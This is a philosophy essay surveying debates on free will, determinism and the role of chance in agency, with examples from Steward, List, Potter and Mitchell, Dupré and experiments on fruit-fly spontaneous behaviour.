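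Her argument requires more openness than most libertarian views do. Kane and Balaguer want some choices to be undetermined. Steward wants the action itself to be undetermined and, according to Clarke's *Agency and Incompatibilism*, to remain so from start to finish. If Ruth's decision at five to twelve made it inevitable that she would throw at noon, she would not settle at noon whether she threw. It must still be possible for her to hold back, however unlikely she is to change her mind.

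Someone might object that science gives better reason to believe in determinism than in agents of this kind. Steward and Law discuss a version of this objection in *Free Will* (2023). When a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers look for the cause and typically find another body that obeys the same laws. Law asks why people shouldn't conclude that everything obeys such laws, including animals. Steward answers that planets are unusually orderly. She borrows an example from Nancy Cartwright in which someone drops a $100 bill in St Mark's Square. Nobody could accurately predict where it will land, even knowing the wind's speed and direction. Steward accepts that physical laws apply to her, but she thinks they limit what she does without fixing it.

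The banknote's path may be determined even if it is unpredictable. But Steward only needs the example to show that success with planets is weak evidence about animals, and that seems fair.

### Dogs, spiders and perhaps earthworms

Steward thinks many animals have two-way powers. A dog, for example, can urinate now or run after a stick. A spider has much less freedom, but it may still settle where to build its web or which way to walk. Clarke reports that Steward counts cows and spiders, "and perhaps earthworms", as agents. Plants do not qualify, because in the right conditions a green plant can't help photosynthesising.

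Her best example is *Portia*, a jumping spider that eats other spiders. Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one in the rainforest of north-eastern Australia as it tried several ways to lure another spider from the middle of its web. When these failed, it disappeared for about an hour. It reappeared on a rock high above the web, let itself down on a thread, swung in and ate its prey. Steward grants that instinct gave *Portia* the goal of catching spiders, but argues that *Portia* settled how to reach that goal as it hunted.

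She draws the line there partly because of what she thinks agency is for. In The Philosophers' Magazine she suggests that it evolved in creatures with several, sometimes competing, goals. They have to work out where to go and how to divide their efforts, often when no answer is best, and a fixed response to each situation would serve them badly. She also thinks her account fits the ordinary concept of an agent. The blog post *A Metaphysics for Freedom #3* (2020) quotes her list of that concept's features: an agent can move its body, has some kind of subjective point of view, has at least simple states such as wanting and perceiving, and settles some of its own movements. In *Animal Agency*, Steward (2009) cites evidence from developmental psychology that children acquire a basic concept of agency very early, before they have a full concept of belief or desire.

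*Portia*'s detour is strong evidence of something like an intention, since she seems to have pursued one aim for an hour, partly without seeing her prey. But it is no evidence that her route was undetermined. If the state of her brain had fixed every step, Wilcox and Jackson would have seen the same behaviour. So the detour supports Steward's claim that spiders are agents, but not her claim that agents need an open future.

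### Two ways of settling a question

Clarke accepts that agents settle things, but he doubts that they must do so in Steward's sense. He imagines trying to find out whether Oswald acted alone in killing Kennedy. He reads, talks to people who know about the case, and makes up his mind, which settles whether he believes that Oswald acted alone. If determinism is true, conditions in the distant past had already settled what he would believe, in the sense that they guaranteed it. But he hadn't made up his mind before then, so he also settled the question, in a different sense that is compatible with the first.

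Steward partly anticipates this. She allows that in a row of four falling dominoes, the fall of the third may settle whether the fourth falls, even though the push on the first had already determined it, but she denies that the third settles this *at the time* it falls. Clarke's example suggests that people do say that something settles an outcome at a particular time without implying that nothing determined it earlier. When he raised the problem at a conference in 2014, Steward said that a later part of her book dealt with it, but he couldn't work out which part she meant.

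Intentions give another reason to separate the two meanings of "settle". On Bratman's account, Ruth settles what to do when she forms the intention to throw, though she may still reconsider. Clarke makes the same point about deciding to attend a conference next year, which settles the matter even though he can reopen it. People settle questions in this sense all the time, whether or not physics leaves the future open.

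Eagle objects that Steward has read too much into the ordinary concept of agency. People used to think that animals were well adapted to their surroundings because a designer had made them that way. When they learned about evolution, they stopped believing in the designer but rightly went on calling animals well adapted. Eagle thinks the concept of agency would survive in the same way if physicists found deterministic laws for every part of an animal's body. A vet would still say that the dog had bitten her. Steward could answer that the vet would be mistaken, but she would need a reason to prefer that answer to Eagle's view that the vet had been talking all along about something compatible with determinism.

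### The right causes

Compatibilists accept that the past may have determined both a person's throwing a ball and her arm's jerking, so they distinguish the two by what caused the movement. She throws on purpose if her intention produces and guides the throw, whatever produced the intention.

Mayr defends a version of this answer with the story of a bank clerk. Robbers threaten the clerk so frighteningly that he can't resist, and he opens the safe. The threats made his action necessary in the circumstances, but he is still the one who opens the safe, and if he had been away it might have stayed shut. Suppose instead that the robbers know the code and have already set the safe to open by itself in five minutes. It will then open whatever the clerk does, so he contributes nothing to its opening. If determinism is true, the past fixes Ruth's throw the way the threats fixed the clerk's action,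 by making her throw and not by making the ball fly whatever she does.

A critic might say that Ruth would still be passive, like someone who catches a virus, whose body plays a part but who doesn't *do* anything. Mayr answers that the patient is passive because the factors that mattered most were external to her, whereas Ruth is active to the extent that her throw depended on her more than on her surroundings. Someone who didn't care about prizes might have walked past the same can, and Ruth would still have thrown if the can had been blue. Mayr also considers Martin Luther's reputed words, "Here I stand; I can do no other." If they were literally true and Luther's character left him only one course, his character would have made it necessary that he *acted* as he did. If a seizure had moved his body in the same way, the movement would not have expressed his character.

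But Ruth didn't create her own character, and if determinism is true, its causes go back to long before she was born. Replying to a related point in Locke, Mayr gives the example of a piece of metal magnetized by an electric current. The current made it inevitable that the metal would attract certain other metals, but the magnet still does the attracting. Likewise, Ruth can be active even though other things made her the way she is. This doesn't show that she deserves praise or blame, and Mayr allows that Luther may not have been morally responsible if he couldn't have done otherwise.

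Compatibilists still need to explain which causes count as the agent's own. It isn't enough for a cause to be inside her body. Mayr points out that when a poison destroys someone's blood cells, the person isn't destroying them. He suggests that the relevant causes must be suitably connected to what makes her the kind of thing she is, but he doesn't work this out in detail. The surgeon's device that gave Alice an intention to sell her house raises the same difficulty. There would be just as much doubt about whose intention it was if the device were deterministic, so the doubt doesn't come from chance.

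### Adapting and deliberating

Mayr also considers whether intentional action has a feature that determinism would rule out. One candidate is flexibility. A cat isn't stalking a bird unless it would change course if the bird moved. But a deterministic system can meet this condition, because the laws that make the cat go left when the bird is on the left may also make it go right when the bird is on the right.

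There is a more serious case that deliberation requires an open future. Anscombe expressed some sympathy for the idea that deliberation and choice would be futile if determinism were true. Van Inwagen argued that nobody can deliberate between two options while believing that only one of them is possible. Mayr answers that deliberation makes sense as long as the result isn't fixed independently of it. If Ruth will throw only because she is about to think it over and decide to throw, her thinking isn't futile.

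Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List's Theory on Free Will*, reverses van Inwagen's argument by comparing two cases. In the first, you expect to compare your options, find the best one and take it. You have a reason to deliberate because you don't yet know which option it will be, even if the process can end in only one way. In the second, you expect that after comparing your options you might still do any of them, and it is hard to see why you would bother. The second case is a little unfair, since deliberating might make the best option more likely without making it certain. But the first is enough to show that people can deliberate without supposing that their choice is undetermined.

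Another worry is that particles can't respond to reasons, so if particles determine what Ruth does, she can't either. Mayr answers with the example of a computer programmed to cut energy costs. It takes account of the fact that insulation reduces heating bills, though its workings may be completely determined. The computer handles reasons about how to reach a fixed goal, but people can also ask whether their goals are worth having. Mayr leaves open whether they could do that in a deterministic world. He thinks he can leave this open because animals without language act intentionally even though they can't question their goals. That deals with Anscombe's suggestion about animals, but Ruth may still need an open future to ask herself whether prizes are worth wanting.

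### Determined particles and undetermined choices

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, Christian List agrees with Steward that agents need more than one possible course of action, and with the compatibilists that the laws of physics may be deterministic. He reconciles these claims by arguing that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and indeterministic at another.

A small example shows how. Suppose that a system's exact physical state, or micro-state, is either a1 or a2. Both count as the same state in a coarser description, the macro-state A. An example of a macro-state might be wanting chocolate and believing that there is some in the kitchen, since many different arrangements of neurons could amount to that. The laws then take the system one step forward:

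| Micro-state now | Macro-state now | Micro-state next | Macro-state next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | b1 | B |
| a2 | A | c1 | C |

Each micro-state has only one possible successor, so the system is deterministic at that level. But at the level of beliefs and desires, the same state can lead to different outcomes. A person who wants chocolate and believes it is in the kitchen can go there or stay on the sofa, and that desire and belief don't determine which will happen.

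List thinks that the coarser level is the right one for questions about what people can do. He argues that unemployment is real even though quantum mechanics has no term for it, and that we should likewise look to the best theories of human behaviour to find out whether humans have options. Economists, for instance, draw decision trees in which a person can take several branches. He also claims that explaining people's actions by their intentions presupposes such options. On his account, free will requires intentional agency, alternative possibilities and control of one's actions by one's mental states. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) applies the same conditions to machines. He accepts that if psychology turned out to be deterministic at its own level, free will as he defines it would not exist.

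### Is the openness only in the description?

Kokko objects that the system still has an exact micro-state. If it is in a1, it will go to B, and C was never going to happen. The openness seems to come from leaving out the micro-state, which determines the outcome.

In the replay argument, if physics is deterministic and God puts every particle back where it was, Alice gives the same answer in all 1,000 replays. Her answers can vary only if God restores her psychological state but lets the particles differ. List treats Steward as an ally, but Steward would probably not accept this variation as openness, because she thinks agents settle things that "really could" have gone another way.

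List replies that the objection changes the subject. Indeterminism at the level of choices means that the state at that level doesn't determine the next one. Pointing to a1 only repeats that the system is deterministic at a lower level, which he has already granted. He also doesn't think that the lowest level must settle the question, because there may be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that an endless series of levels, with even-numbered levels deterministic and odd-numbered ones indeterministic, is at least coherent. He answers the suggestion that people only *believe* they have several options by saying that decision theorists distinguish the options someone has from the ones she notices.

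List is right that the two descriptions don't contradict each other, but even a simple deterministic system can have this kind of openness. Suppose we call the numbers from the simple pseudo-random generator whose series began 6, 1, 8 "low" if they are below 8 and "high" otherwise. The low number 6 is followed by 1, which is also low, but the low number 1 is followed by 8, which is high. If we know only that a number is low, the next could be either. Yet nobody would say that the generator has a choice, and List would agree, because it has no intentions. His case therefore depends on whether the sciences of human behaviour treat choices as undetermined.

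Kokko doubts that they do. The models that List cites, including some he helped build, combine a set of options with a rule for choosing among them. They are meant to explain and predict what people choose, and ideally they would predict a single choice. The options are open only until the modeller applies the rule.

Another doubt is whether a coarse state can cause anything. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, argue that coarse-graining alone gives a higher level no causal power over the lower one, because the higher state can't change unless the lower one does. List answers this sort of worry by saying that a cause is whatever makes the difference to its effect. Many arrangements of neurons could embody a taxi driver's intention to go to Victoria Station. With a different one of these arrangements, the taxi would probably still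 have gone there, but with a different intention it would not have. This seems a good reason to call the intention a cause, and it would be just as good if the driver's psychology were deterministic.

### Does chance come back?

If someone in exactly the same psychological state could go to the kitchen or stay on the sofa, the luck objection seems to apply at the psychological level. List acknowledges that he faces this problem and that standard compatibilists don't. He replies that having several options is different from choosing among them at random. A person may be able to do either of two things and still endorse only one. He thinks her choice isn't just luck if she goes to the kitchen because she endorses going and her intention makes the difference to whether she goes.

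Kokko asks whether the agent could endorse going and still stay on the sofa. If she could, she does what she endorses partly by luck. Luther would have had to say that he was lucky not to recant, since he might have done so against everything he stood for. If the agent couldn't, her endorsement and her options together determine what she does. Her psychology would then be deterministic, which List has said would rule out free will.

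Kokko recommends the second answer. Ruth's situation and abilities should leave her options open, and her reasons should then determine which one she takes. On this view, she could throw the ball or go to the raffle, in the sense that nothing except her own reasons would stop her from doing either. Kokko thinks this preserves what people want from alternative possibilities without leaving the final choice to chance.

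List may concede more in his reply than he means to about acting on an intention, as opposed to acting freely. The woman goes to the kitchen on purpose because she endorses going and her intention gets her there. The fact that she could have stayed on the sofa doesn't make her going any more intentional. But Kokko's remedy also requires more determinism than acting on an intention does. He worries that chance will make people act against their better reasons, which can't happen when their reasons are equal. If an undetermined event in Ruth's brain leads her to choose the can over the raffle, which she likes just as well, she still has as much reason to do what she does as to do anything else.

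## What use could chance be to an agent?

Kokko wants an agent's reasons to settle what it does, which leaves little use for chance. Other writers suggest that chance could give an agent ideas, break ties, make the agent harder for a rival to predict, or leave some physical outcomes open for the agent to settle. Chance might be useful in any of these ways without giving the agent more control over what it does.

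### Chance supplies the options

In a two-stage model, chance comes before the choice. Possible actions come to mind partly at random, and the agent then compares them and picks one for her own reasons. The Information Philosopher, a website on the history of the free will debate, credits the psychologist William James with the only nineteenth-century version. It lists ten later versions. Most of their inventors worked independently and apparently didn't know about James's.

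Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, also traces the model to James, in a lecture published in 1884. But the example in that lecture fits the model only loosely, because James treats both of his routes home, Divinity Avenue and Oxford Street, as open to him and also calls the choice between them a matter of chance.

The philosopher Karl Popper at first rejected a model of this kind. The physicist Arthur Compton had suggested that the mind might select one of several undetermined events among the particles of the brain, which the nervous system would then amplify until a muscle moved. Popper objected that this would make every decision a snap decision, or a series of them, and therefore a matter of chance. Frederick (2010) recounts in *Popper and Free Will* that Popper later saw he had mistaken the random events for the decision. These events only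 provide a range of possibilities. The decision is the selection from that range, which need not be random even if the range is. Similarly, people may get new ideas at random, but they can criticise those ideas and drop the bad ones before acting on any.

Frederick points out that the act of selection must itself be either determined or undetermined, and if it is undetermined, chance seems to come back. Popper's answer was "plastic control", in which a person's aims, standards and theories guide a decision without fixing it, much as the rules of harmony guide a composer who sometimes breaks them. Frederick is not satisfied, because the freedom consists in whatever the aims and standards leave open, and that part of the decision still looks like chance.

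Daniel Dennett's *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978) avoids this problem by keeping chance out of the selection. Dennett is a compatibilist, but he offers libertarians a model he thinks should satisfy them. Peped's *Extract 10* quotes the central passage, which describes a "consideration-generator" that produces a partly undetermined series of considerations. The agent rejects some as irrelevant, perhaps without noticing, and uses the rest in her reasoning. If she is reasonable, the considerations she uses explain what she decides.

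In Alfred Mele's more specific version, from 1995, chance affects which of the agent's own beliefs come to mind while she deliberates. Her judgement about what is best can then determine what she does. Mele doesn't commit himself to the model, but he notes that people have little control over what occurs to them even if determinism is true. Making this undetermined would therefore take away no control they would otherwise have had.

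On this model, the replays differ in what occurs to Alice. Suppose that in 300 of 1,000 replays she thinks of the fact that the garage will tell the neighbour about the dent anyway. Whenever she thinks of this, she concludes that lying is pointless and tells the truth. Otherwise, she lies. The answers still split 300 to 700, but remembering the garage now explains why she told the truth rather than lied. She would make the same decision in both worlds of Mele's own luck objection. She may still have been lucky or unlucky in what came to mind, but that kind of luck is familiar and doesn't stop her from acting on an intention she reached by reasoning.

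Random ideas can also be useful, especially when the usual ones have failed. Potter reports that when an animal's actions aren't achieving its goals, its brain can release norepinephrine, a chemical that disrupts settled patterns of activity and lets other options emerge. He adds that the search for options is never completely random, because an agent's experience and habits of thought limit which ideas are likely to occur to it.

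The main objection is that this use of chance doesn't require indeterminism. A deterministic process that produced equally varied ideas would serve Alice just as well, since she could think of the same things, reject the same ones and act for the same reasons. Only the replays would differ, because the same idea would come to her every time. In reply, The Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* argues that someone with a big enough computer could work out the rule behind a pseudo-random process and alter it, but nobody could control quantum events this way.

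That difference matters only if somebody is trying to manipulate Alice's thoughts, and such a person might not need to predict them, since they could just mention the garage. The two-stage model therefore gives libertarians an open future without harming intentional action, but the agent's control comes entirely from the selection.

### Breaking ties

In a story philosophers have told for centuries, a donkey starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. The shopper with the two identical tins of tomatoes just takes one. Potter suggests that in such cases people let random activity in the brain settle the matter, because they usually have a good reason to do something rather than nothing.

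He thinks people do the same when they care about the result but have no time to find out which option is better. They may also settle the small details of their movements this way, which is how he interprets some well-known experiments on when people move their hands.

Choosing by chance saves the shopper time, and she still gets what she wanted, because she intended to get a tin of tomatoes and either tin fulfils that intention. This holds only if the options are equal for her purposes. If one tin is dented, she would do better to take a few seconds to compare them than to choose by chance.

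She could also break the tie with a fixed rule, such as always taking the tin on the left. A fixed rule can fail when two agents both follow it. Suppose two people meet in a corridor with windows along one side. Each steps towards the windows, finds the other in the way, steps back towards the wall, and finds the other there too. If both keep doing this, they will never get past. If each tosses a coin before every step to choose a side, they have an even chance of getting past at each attempt. On average they will need two attempts, and the chance that they are still stuck after five is 1 in 32.

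Early Ethernet networks relied on the same idea. When messages from two computers collided on a shared cable, each computer waited a random time before trying again. Pseudo-random numbers were good enough, as long as the two computers didn't keep producing the same ones. Like the people in the corridor, the computers had to choose independently of each other, but their choices could still be determined.

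### Keeping an opponent guessing

An opponent gives an agent a stronger reason to use chance. In the game of matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, showing heads or tails. Suppose Ruth plays against the stallholder, and she pays him 1 if the coins match, while he pays her 1 if they differ.

If Ruth shows heads 60 per cent of the time, choosing afresh in each round, and the stallholder knows this, his best reply is to show heads every time. In 60 per cent of the rounds he wins 1, and in the other 40 per cent he loses 1, so he gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round, or about 20 over a hundred rounds. If Ruth mixes heads and tails evenly, the coins match half the time whatever he shows, and her average loss is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

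| How often Ruth shows heads | The stallholder's best reply | Ruth's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Always heads | 1 |
| 75% | Always heads | 0.5 |
| 60% | Always heads | 0.2 |
| 50% | Either; it makes no difference | 0 |

The even mix is what game theorists call a mixed strategy, a rule for choosing among actions with set probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any game like this, where two players have finitely many options and one wins what the other loses, each player has a mix that guarantees the best average result that player can secure.

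Showing heads half the time isn't enough. If Ruth alternates between heads and tails, the stallholder will soon notice and win every round. The simple pseudo-random generator from earlier would protect her only a little better. If she showed heads when it gave a number below 8 and tails otherwise, she would show heads exactly eight times over its full cycle of sixteen numbers. An opponent who only counted heads would learn nothing useful, but one who knew the rule and the last number could win all sixteen rounds.

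Ruth therefore needs a series that the stallholder can't predict. A radioactive source would provide one, but so would a much better pseudo-random generator with a secret seed. Ruth has more reason than Alice to worry about someone working out the rule, because the stallholder has a motive to do so. An undetermined source would protect her against an opponent with unlimited computing power. At a village fair, she could just toss a coin out of the stallholder's sight. The toss may well be determined, but he can't predict it.

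In this game, Ruth intends to toss a coin before each round and show whichever side lands up. If the coin lands tails, she then shows tails on purpose. If asked why she showed tails, she could answer, "Because the coin landed tails," and if asked why she followed the coin, "So that he couldn't guess." But until the toss, she had no intention of showing tails rather than heads. If the coin had landed heads, she would have shown heads and carried out the same policy.

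Her policy leaves a detail open, as Bratman's plan to fly home did, and she fills it in with a toss. Chance affects which side of the coin she chooses to show, but only because she decided to let it. Alice, by contrast, never agreed to the surgeon's device that might have given her an intention to sell her house.

The policy also works only if Ruth keeps to it. Suppose she dislikes showing tails, and tosses once more whenever the coin lands tails. She will then show heads on half the first tosses and on half the repeats, which makes 0.5 + 0.25 = 75 per cent of the time. If the stallholder works this out, she will lose 0.5 a round. (Making up a random series in her head would be risky too, since people are bad at it, as are language models.)

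If the stallholder is also choosing at random with even odds, Ruth will do equally well on average whichever side she shows, so she has no reason to obey the coin in any particular round. She does have a reason to adopt the policy of obeying it, because the stallholder could exploit any departure he could discover. This supports treating the policy as what she intends. The policy gives her a guarantee against being outguessed that no fixed choice could, but she gives up control over which side she shows in each round.

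### Causal slack

An agent in a deterministic world could use chance in all of these ways, at least if "chance" includes events that are merely unpredictable. Potter and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell think indeterminism has a more basic role, because without it an agent could not cause anything as an agent.

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, argue that a living thing as a whole can be a cause. O'Connor treats an agent's power to cause decisions as basic, but they want to explain it by how the organism is put together. Their argument about physics has three steps:

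1. If the state of a system's smallest parts, together with the laws that govern them, fixed what happened next, there would be nothing left for the organisation of the whole to settle.
2. According to quantum mechanics, the state of the smallest parts gives only probabilities for what happens next. Potter and Mitchell call the resulting room for other causes "causal slack".
3. In many physical systems, chance alone settles which possibility comes about. But natural selection and learning have organised living things so that they steer towards outcomes that help them to survive.

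Indeterminism is therefore necessary for agent causation on their view, but not sufficient. It is one of eight conditions. The others include having a boundary with the environment, generating activity from within, and having a history that makes the system's internal states meaningful to the system itself.

Potter and Mitchell also argue that an organism's behaviour doesn't come from one part alone. When a bacterium swims towards food, a receptor detects the food and sends a chemical signal that affects the flagellum, the whip-like tail that drives the cell. The state of the cell's metabolism alters how this pathway works, so the same food can lead to different behaviour, and the pathway alone isn't the cause of the swimming. Similarly, a neuron may fire when enough signals reach it within a short time, regardless of their exact timing. Because many different arrangements of signals have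 the same effect, Potter and Mitchell attribute the effect to the pattern those arrangements share. List gave a similar reason for calling a taxi driver's intention a cause.

In a chapter of Potter's thesis, the two of them apply this view to the luck objection. They think the physical state of the brain only ever fixes a range of possible futures. On this view, indeterminism is not an occasional quantum jolt in an otherwise deterministic brain, so no single jolt is responsible for Ruth's throwing the ball. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (Potter, Ellis and Mitchell, 2025) defends the underlying claim that the universe is not deterministic.

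They side with Buchak against van Inwagen's claim that Alice's answer has a definite probability before she starts to deliberate. Her brain could not store odds for every possible action in every situation she might meet. She also gives weights to her wish to be honest and her wish to protect her brother as she thinks, rather than starting with fixed ones. If she ends up favouring honesty, this explains why she tells the truth rather than lies.

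Potter and Mitchell compare her decision to a system settling into a stable state. Once her brain has nearly settled on telling the truth, it can't suddenly jump to lying, although she could still stop, think again and gradually change her mind. They therefore drop many libertarians' requirement that a free agent must be able to choose otherwise right up to the moment of decision. They agree with critics that being able to act against all their reasoning at the last moment would make people less free.

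This answers the luck objection at the moment of decision, but the objection can also be raised about the weighing. Alice may start deliberating in the same state in two replays, yet give more weight to honesty in one and to her brother in the other, with no prior reason for the difference. Potter and Mitchell grant that she doesn't completely control how she comes to weigh her reasons, but they answer that she controls this noisy process well enough to get what she cares about. That seems a good defence of her acting on her own intentions, but it means that she copes with noise rather than gaining control from it.

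### Does the slack do any work?

The philosopher Philip Goff, in *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, objects that fixing the probability of an action constrains an agent no less than fixing the action. He imagines deciding whether to water his dragon tree. If physics makes it 90 per cent likely that his particles will move as they would if he watered it, he isn't free to change that probability. Frederick reports that Popper raised a similar objection to Compton's model. If statistical laws fix how often each kind of brain event happens, an agent who selects among those events must, over a long enough series, select each kind at the fixed frequency. Popper concluded that free agents must be able to interfere even with statistical laws.

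Potter and Mitchell would answer that physics doesn't give definite probabilities for whole actions. If they are wrong, the brain's organisation must either change the probabilities that physics gives, which would break the laws of physics, or work through them. If it works through them, it isn't clear what the organisation settles that physics had left open.

One of their own examples suggests that organisation can affect what a system's parts do without indeterminism. A computer's hardware and software constrain how electrons flow through it, but they would do so just as well if the electrons obeyed deterministic laws, and engineers try to stop random disturbances from affecting the result. The example shows that organisation makes a difference to what the parts do, as Mayr also argued, but not that it needs indeterminism to do so. *The libertarian predicament* (2016) makes the related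 objection that the main agent-causal theories can't show why indeterminism is necessary, because they treat agent causation as an extra factor that turns an intentional action into a free one.

Slack might be useful as a source of possibilities. According to *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* (2023), the huge randomness among molecules lets higher levels of an organism select the outcomes that serve its purposes. This resembles a two-stage model on a tiny scale, and the same objection applies, since a cell can select among the results of molecular collisions whether or not the molecules' movements are determined.

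### Does openness weaken ownership?

Tom Clark, a critic of libertarianism, goes further in *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (October 2025), a commentary on Potter and Mitchell's chapter. He argues that an open future would weaken the link between a choice and its owner. For a choice to be mine, he says, it must be traceable to my character, my wishes and any deliberation behind it. He thinks tracing it to them would show that they made it necessary. The power to choose otherwise in exactly the same situation would then be a power to do something they didn't lead to, which would "separate me from my choice".

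Clark also draws an objection from Potter and Mitchell's own account, in which an agent gains control when the organisation of the whole limits what the undetermined parts can do. The control seems to come from the limits, so he sees no reason to think that indeterminism makes an action more the agent's own or the agent more responsible for it.

A choice can be traceable without being necessary because, as Anscombe pointed out, causes need not guarantee their effects. So an undetermined choice can still belong to the person who makes it. But Clark seems right that being undetermined doesn't make the choice more hers, just as the possibility of staying on the sofa didn't make going to the kitchen any more intentional.

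Clark's worry, like Kokko's, is most serious when the agent's reasons clearly favour one option. Potter and Mitchell mostly agree with Clark about such cases, since they don't think a free agent needs the power to go against those reasons at the last moment. The remaining dispute is over whether anything valuable depends on the outcome being open at the start of deliberation.

Mitchell thinks people have a choice only if more than one action is open to them. Another critic holds that a person's beliefs, desires and other mental states completely determine what they will do. Mitchell replies that this would give people "so much control that we end up with no choice", and that there is no evidence that mental states determine actions so completely. He may be right about the evidence, but Kokko and other compatibilists deny that choosing requires this openness. If they are right, a person whose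 reasons settle what they will do can still have a choice.

### Order as the thing to explain

All of these proposals assume that the world would be orderly without chance, and ask what chance could add. In *How Much of the Free Will Problem Does (the Right Kind of) Indeterminism Solve?* (*Philosophical Inquiries*, 2013), the philosopher of science John Dupré disagrees with this starting point. He thinks that disorder is the normal state of things, and that we need to explain how some things behave reliably.

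Dupré's example is an explosion, which releases a lot of energy in no particular direction. If it happens inside a strong metal cylinder with a movable piston, most of the energy moves the piston, because it has almost nowhere else to go. Engineers have to add many more constraints before the piston can turn a wheel. He thinks that evolution and learning have built up constraints and abilities in living things in a similar way. People are the densest concentrations of causal order that he knows of, and they impose order on their surroundings, as can be seen in almost any room.

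Dupré used to describe people as miniature first causes, but he came to find this unhelpful because it did not explain what determined the effects a person had. If only a whim determined them, the view was little better than treating free action as random. He now agrees with compatibilists that free action must be compatible with the normal causal order, but he thinks this order has gaps.

Dupré borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Perry between what someone *could* do and what they *might* do. Perry detests Brussels sprouts. He could eat them if served them, since he can lift a fork and chew, but there is no chance that he will unless he acquires some new motive. A conscientious jailer could unlock the prisoner's cell, but he is not going to. Dupré doesn't think this reliability makes either man less free. Acting against one's own goals and principles is usually a sign of weak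 will, so he sees no reason why a free agent must always have some chance of doing it.

By contrast, when Dupré chooses between an apple and an orange, perhaps nothing about him settles which he will take. Some choices fall between these extremes, starting out open until the person settles them by thinking. When Julius Caesar first considered crossing the Rubicon, it may not have been determined whether he would. By deliberating and deciding, he made his crossing almost as reliable as Perry's refusal of sprouts. Ruth does the same on a smaller scale when she promises to meet her friend in five minutes.

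Dupré doubts that laws of any kind govern most of what happens on a large scale, and he accepts that many readers will find this eccentric. He argues that anyone who says that laws cover everything is making a very strong claim and should have to support it. Many physicists would reply that the success of their theories supports it, although scientists can't use those theories to calculate what Caesar will do.

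But his account of agents doesn't depend on this claim. Even if every molecule obeys deterministic laws, heat keeps the molecules in a cell jostling in ways that the cell can't foresee, so reliable behaviour still has to be achieved and explained. On this view, an agent has control to the extent that it can keep chance from spoiling what it is trying to do. Chance isn't the source of that control, but the agent can leave the choice between the apple and the orange to chance because nothing it cares about depends on which one it picks.

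## Where does spontaneous behaviour in animals and people come from?

Dupré thinks reliable behaviour is what needs explaining. But some animals behave less reliably than they could, and experimenters studying spontaneous behaviour in the biologist's sense have found brain circuits that raise and lower the variation in their behaviour. This variation might be noise that the animal fails to suppress, or the brain might produce the variation and use it.

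### Fruit flies in a blank arena

For *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007) tried to remove everything a fruit fly might respond to. They glued each fly to a copper hook and hung it inside a white, evenly lit drum about six centimetres across. The fly could beat its wings but not go anywhere, and a meter measured how hard it tried to turn left or right. Thirteen flies flew like this for half an hour each. Two comparison groups of thirteen flies each had a stripe or a pattern of dashes on the wall, which moved when they tried to turn.

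Nothing around the flies in the blank drum changed, but they kept turning in sudden bursts that resembled the sharp turns flies make in free flight. The researchers tested whether the gaps between bursts looked like noise.

The researchers first compared the flies with the simplest kind of noise, in which bursts come at random but at a constant average rate, like the clicks of a Geiger counter beside a steady source. The flies had more long gaps between bursts than this noise would produce. A simulation in which the rate itself varied at random produced a similar surplus, so the researchers shuffled the order of each fly's gaps without changing their lengths. Shuffling should make no real difference to a process without memory, and they detected none in the simulation. It did make a difference to the flies' data, so the timing of a burst seems to have depended on earlier bursts. The researchers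 also tried a chain of random processes in which each set the rate of the next, but distant gaps were still less strongly linked in this model than in the flies.

Finally, Maye and colleagues used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models, in which a small change can have a disproportionate effect, forecast better than linear ones. The researchers concluded that a few unstable nonlinear processes in the fly's brain, with some added noise, start the turns, and they call this source an "initiator".

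Björn Brembs, one of the researchers, reads the result as evidence that even flies can act spontaneously. On this view, a fly's brain generates varied behaviour rather than just responding to its surroundings with some errors, and evolution can adjust how much the behaviour varies. A female house fly that turned predictably would be easy for a pursuing male to catch. The flies' mixture of short and long gaps also resembles a pattern that is mathematically efficient for finding scattered food.

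However, nobody had a working model of the initiator. The researchers adapted a simulated animal with three nonlinear parts, but they could not make it turn like a fly while keeping its nonlinearity detectable by the forecasting test. The blank drum is also an unusual environment. *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (Censi, Straw and colleagues, 2013) found that a single visual feature could explain 93 per cent of a freely flying fly's turning decisions.

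Variation in a group doesn't show that any single animal's behaviour varies. In *Collective action or individual choice*, Steymans, Pujol-Lereis and colleagues (2021) gave flies a choice between a bright and a dark arm of a maze, and about 70 per cent went to the light. This could mean that seven flies in ten always prefer light, or that every fly has a 0.7 probability of choosing it. The researchers then retested the flies that had chosen light and those that had chosen dark as separate groups. If preferences were fixed, all of the first group and none of the second would choose the light. If all the flies had the same probability, about 70 per cent of each group would. The researchers concluded that lasting differences between flies and spontaneity within each fly both contribute to the choice.

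### Undetermined or only unstable?

Maye and colleagues write that the initiator "falsifies the notion of behavioral determinism", but they also describe the initiator as largely deterministic. They seem to mean only that nobody could predict a fly's next turn from its surroundings.

An unstable system can be unpredictable even to someone who knows the rule it follows. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop any whole number in front of the decimal point, and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. After ten steps the result is 0.2, but starting from 0.3001 it is 0.3024. The original difference of one ten-thousandth has doubled ten times and is now about a tenth. A few steps later, someone who had measured the starting number to only three decimal places could not tell where the series was, even though the starting number and the rule determine every step.

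The fly experiment has the same limit. If a fly's brain magnifies tiny disturbances, its behaviour will be hard to predict whether or not earlier events determined those disturbances. The forecasting test can help distinguish a mostly random process from a mostly nonlinear one, but it can't show where the disturbances came from. Brembs (2013) accepts this in *Flashback*, saying it is unknown whether the disturbances are objectively random. He thinks quantum events must contribute something, but no one has enough data to say how much.

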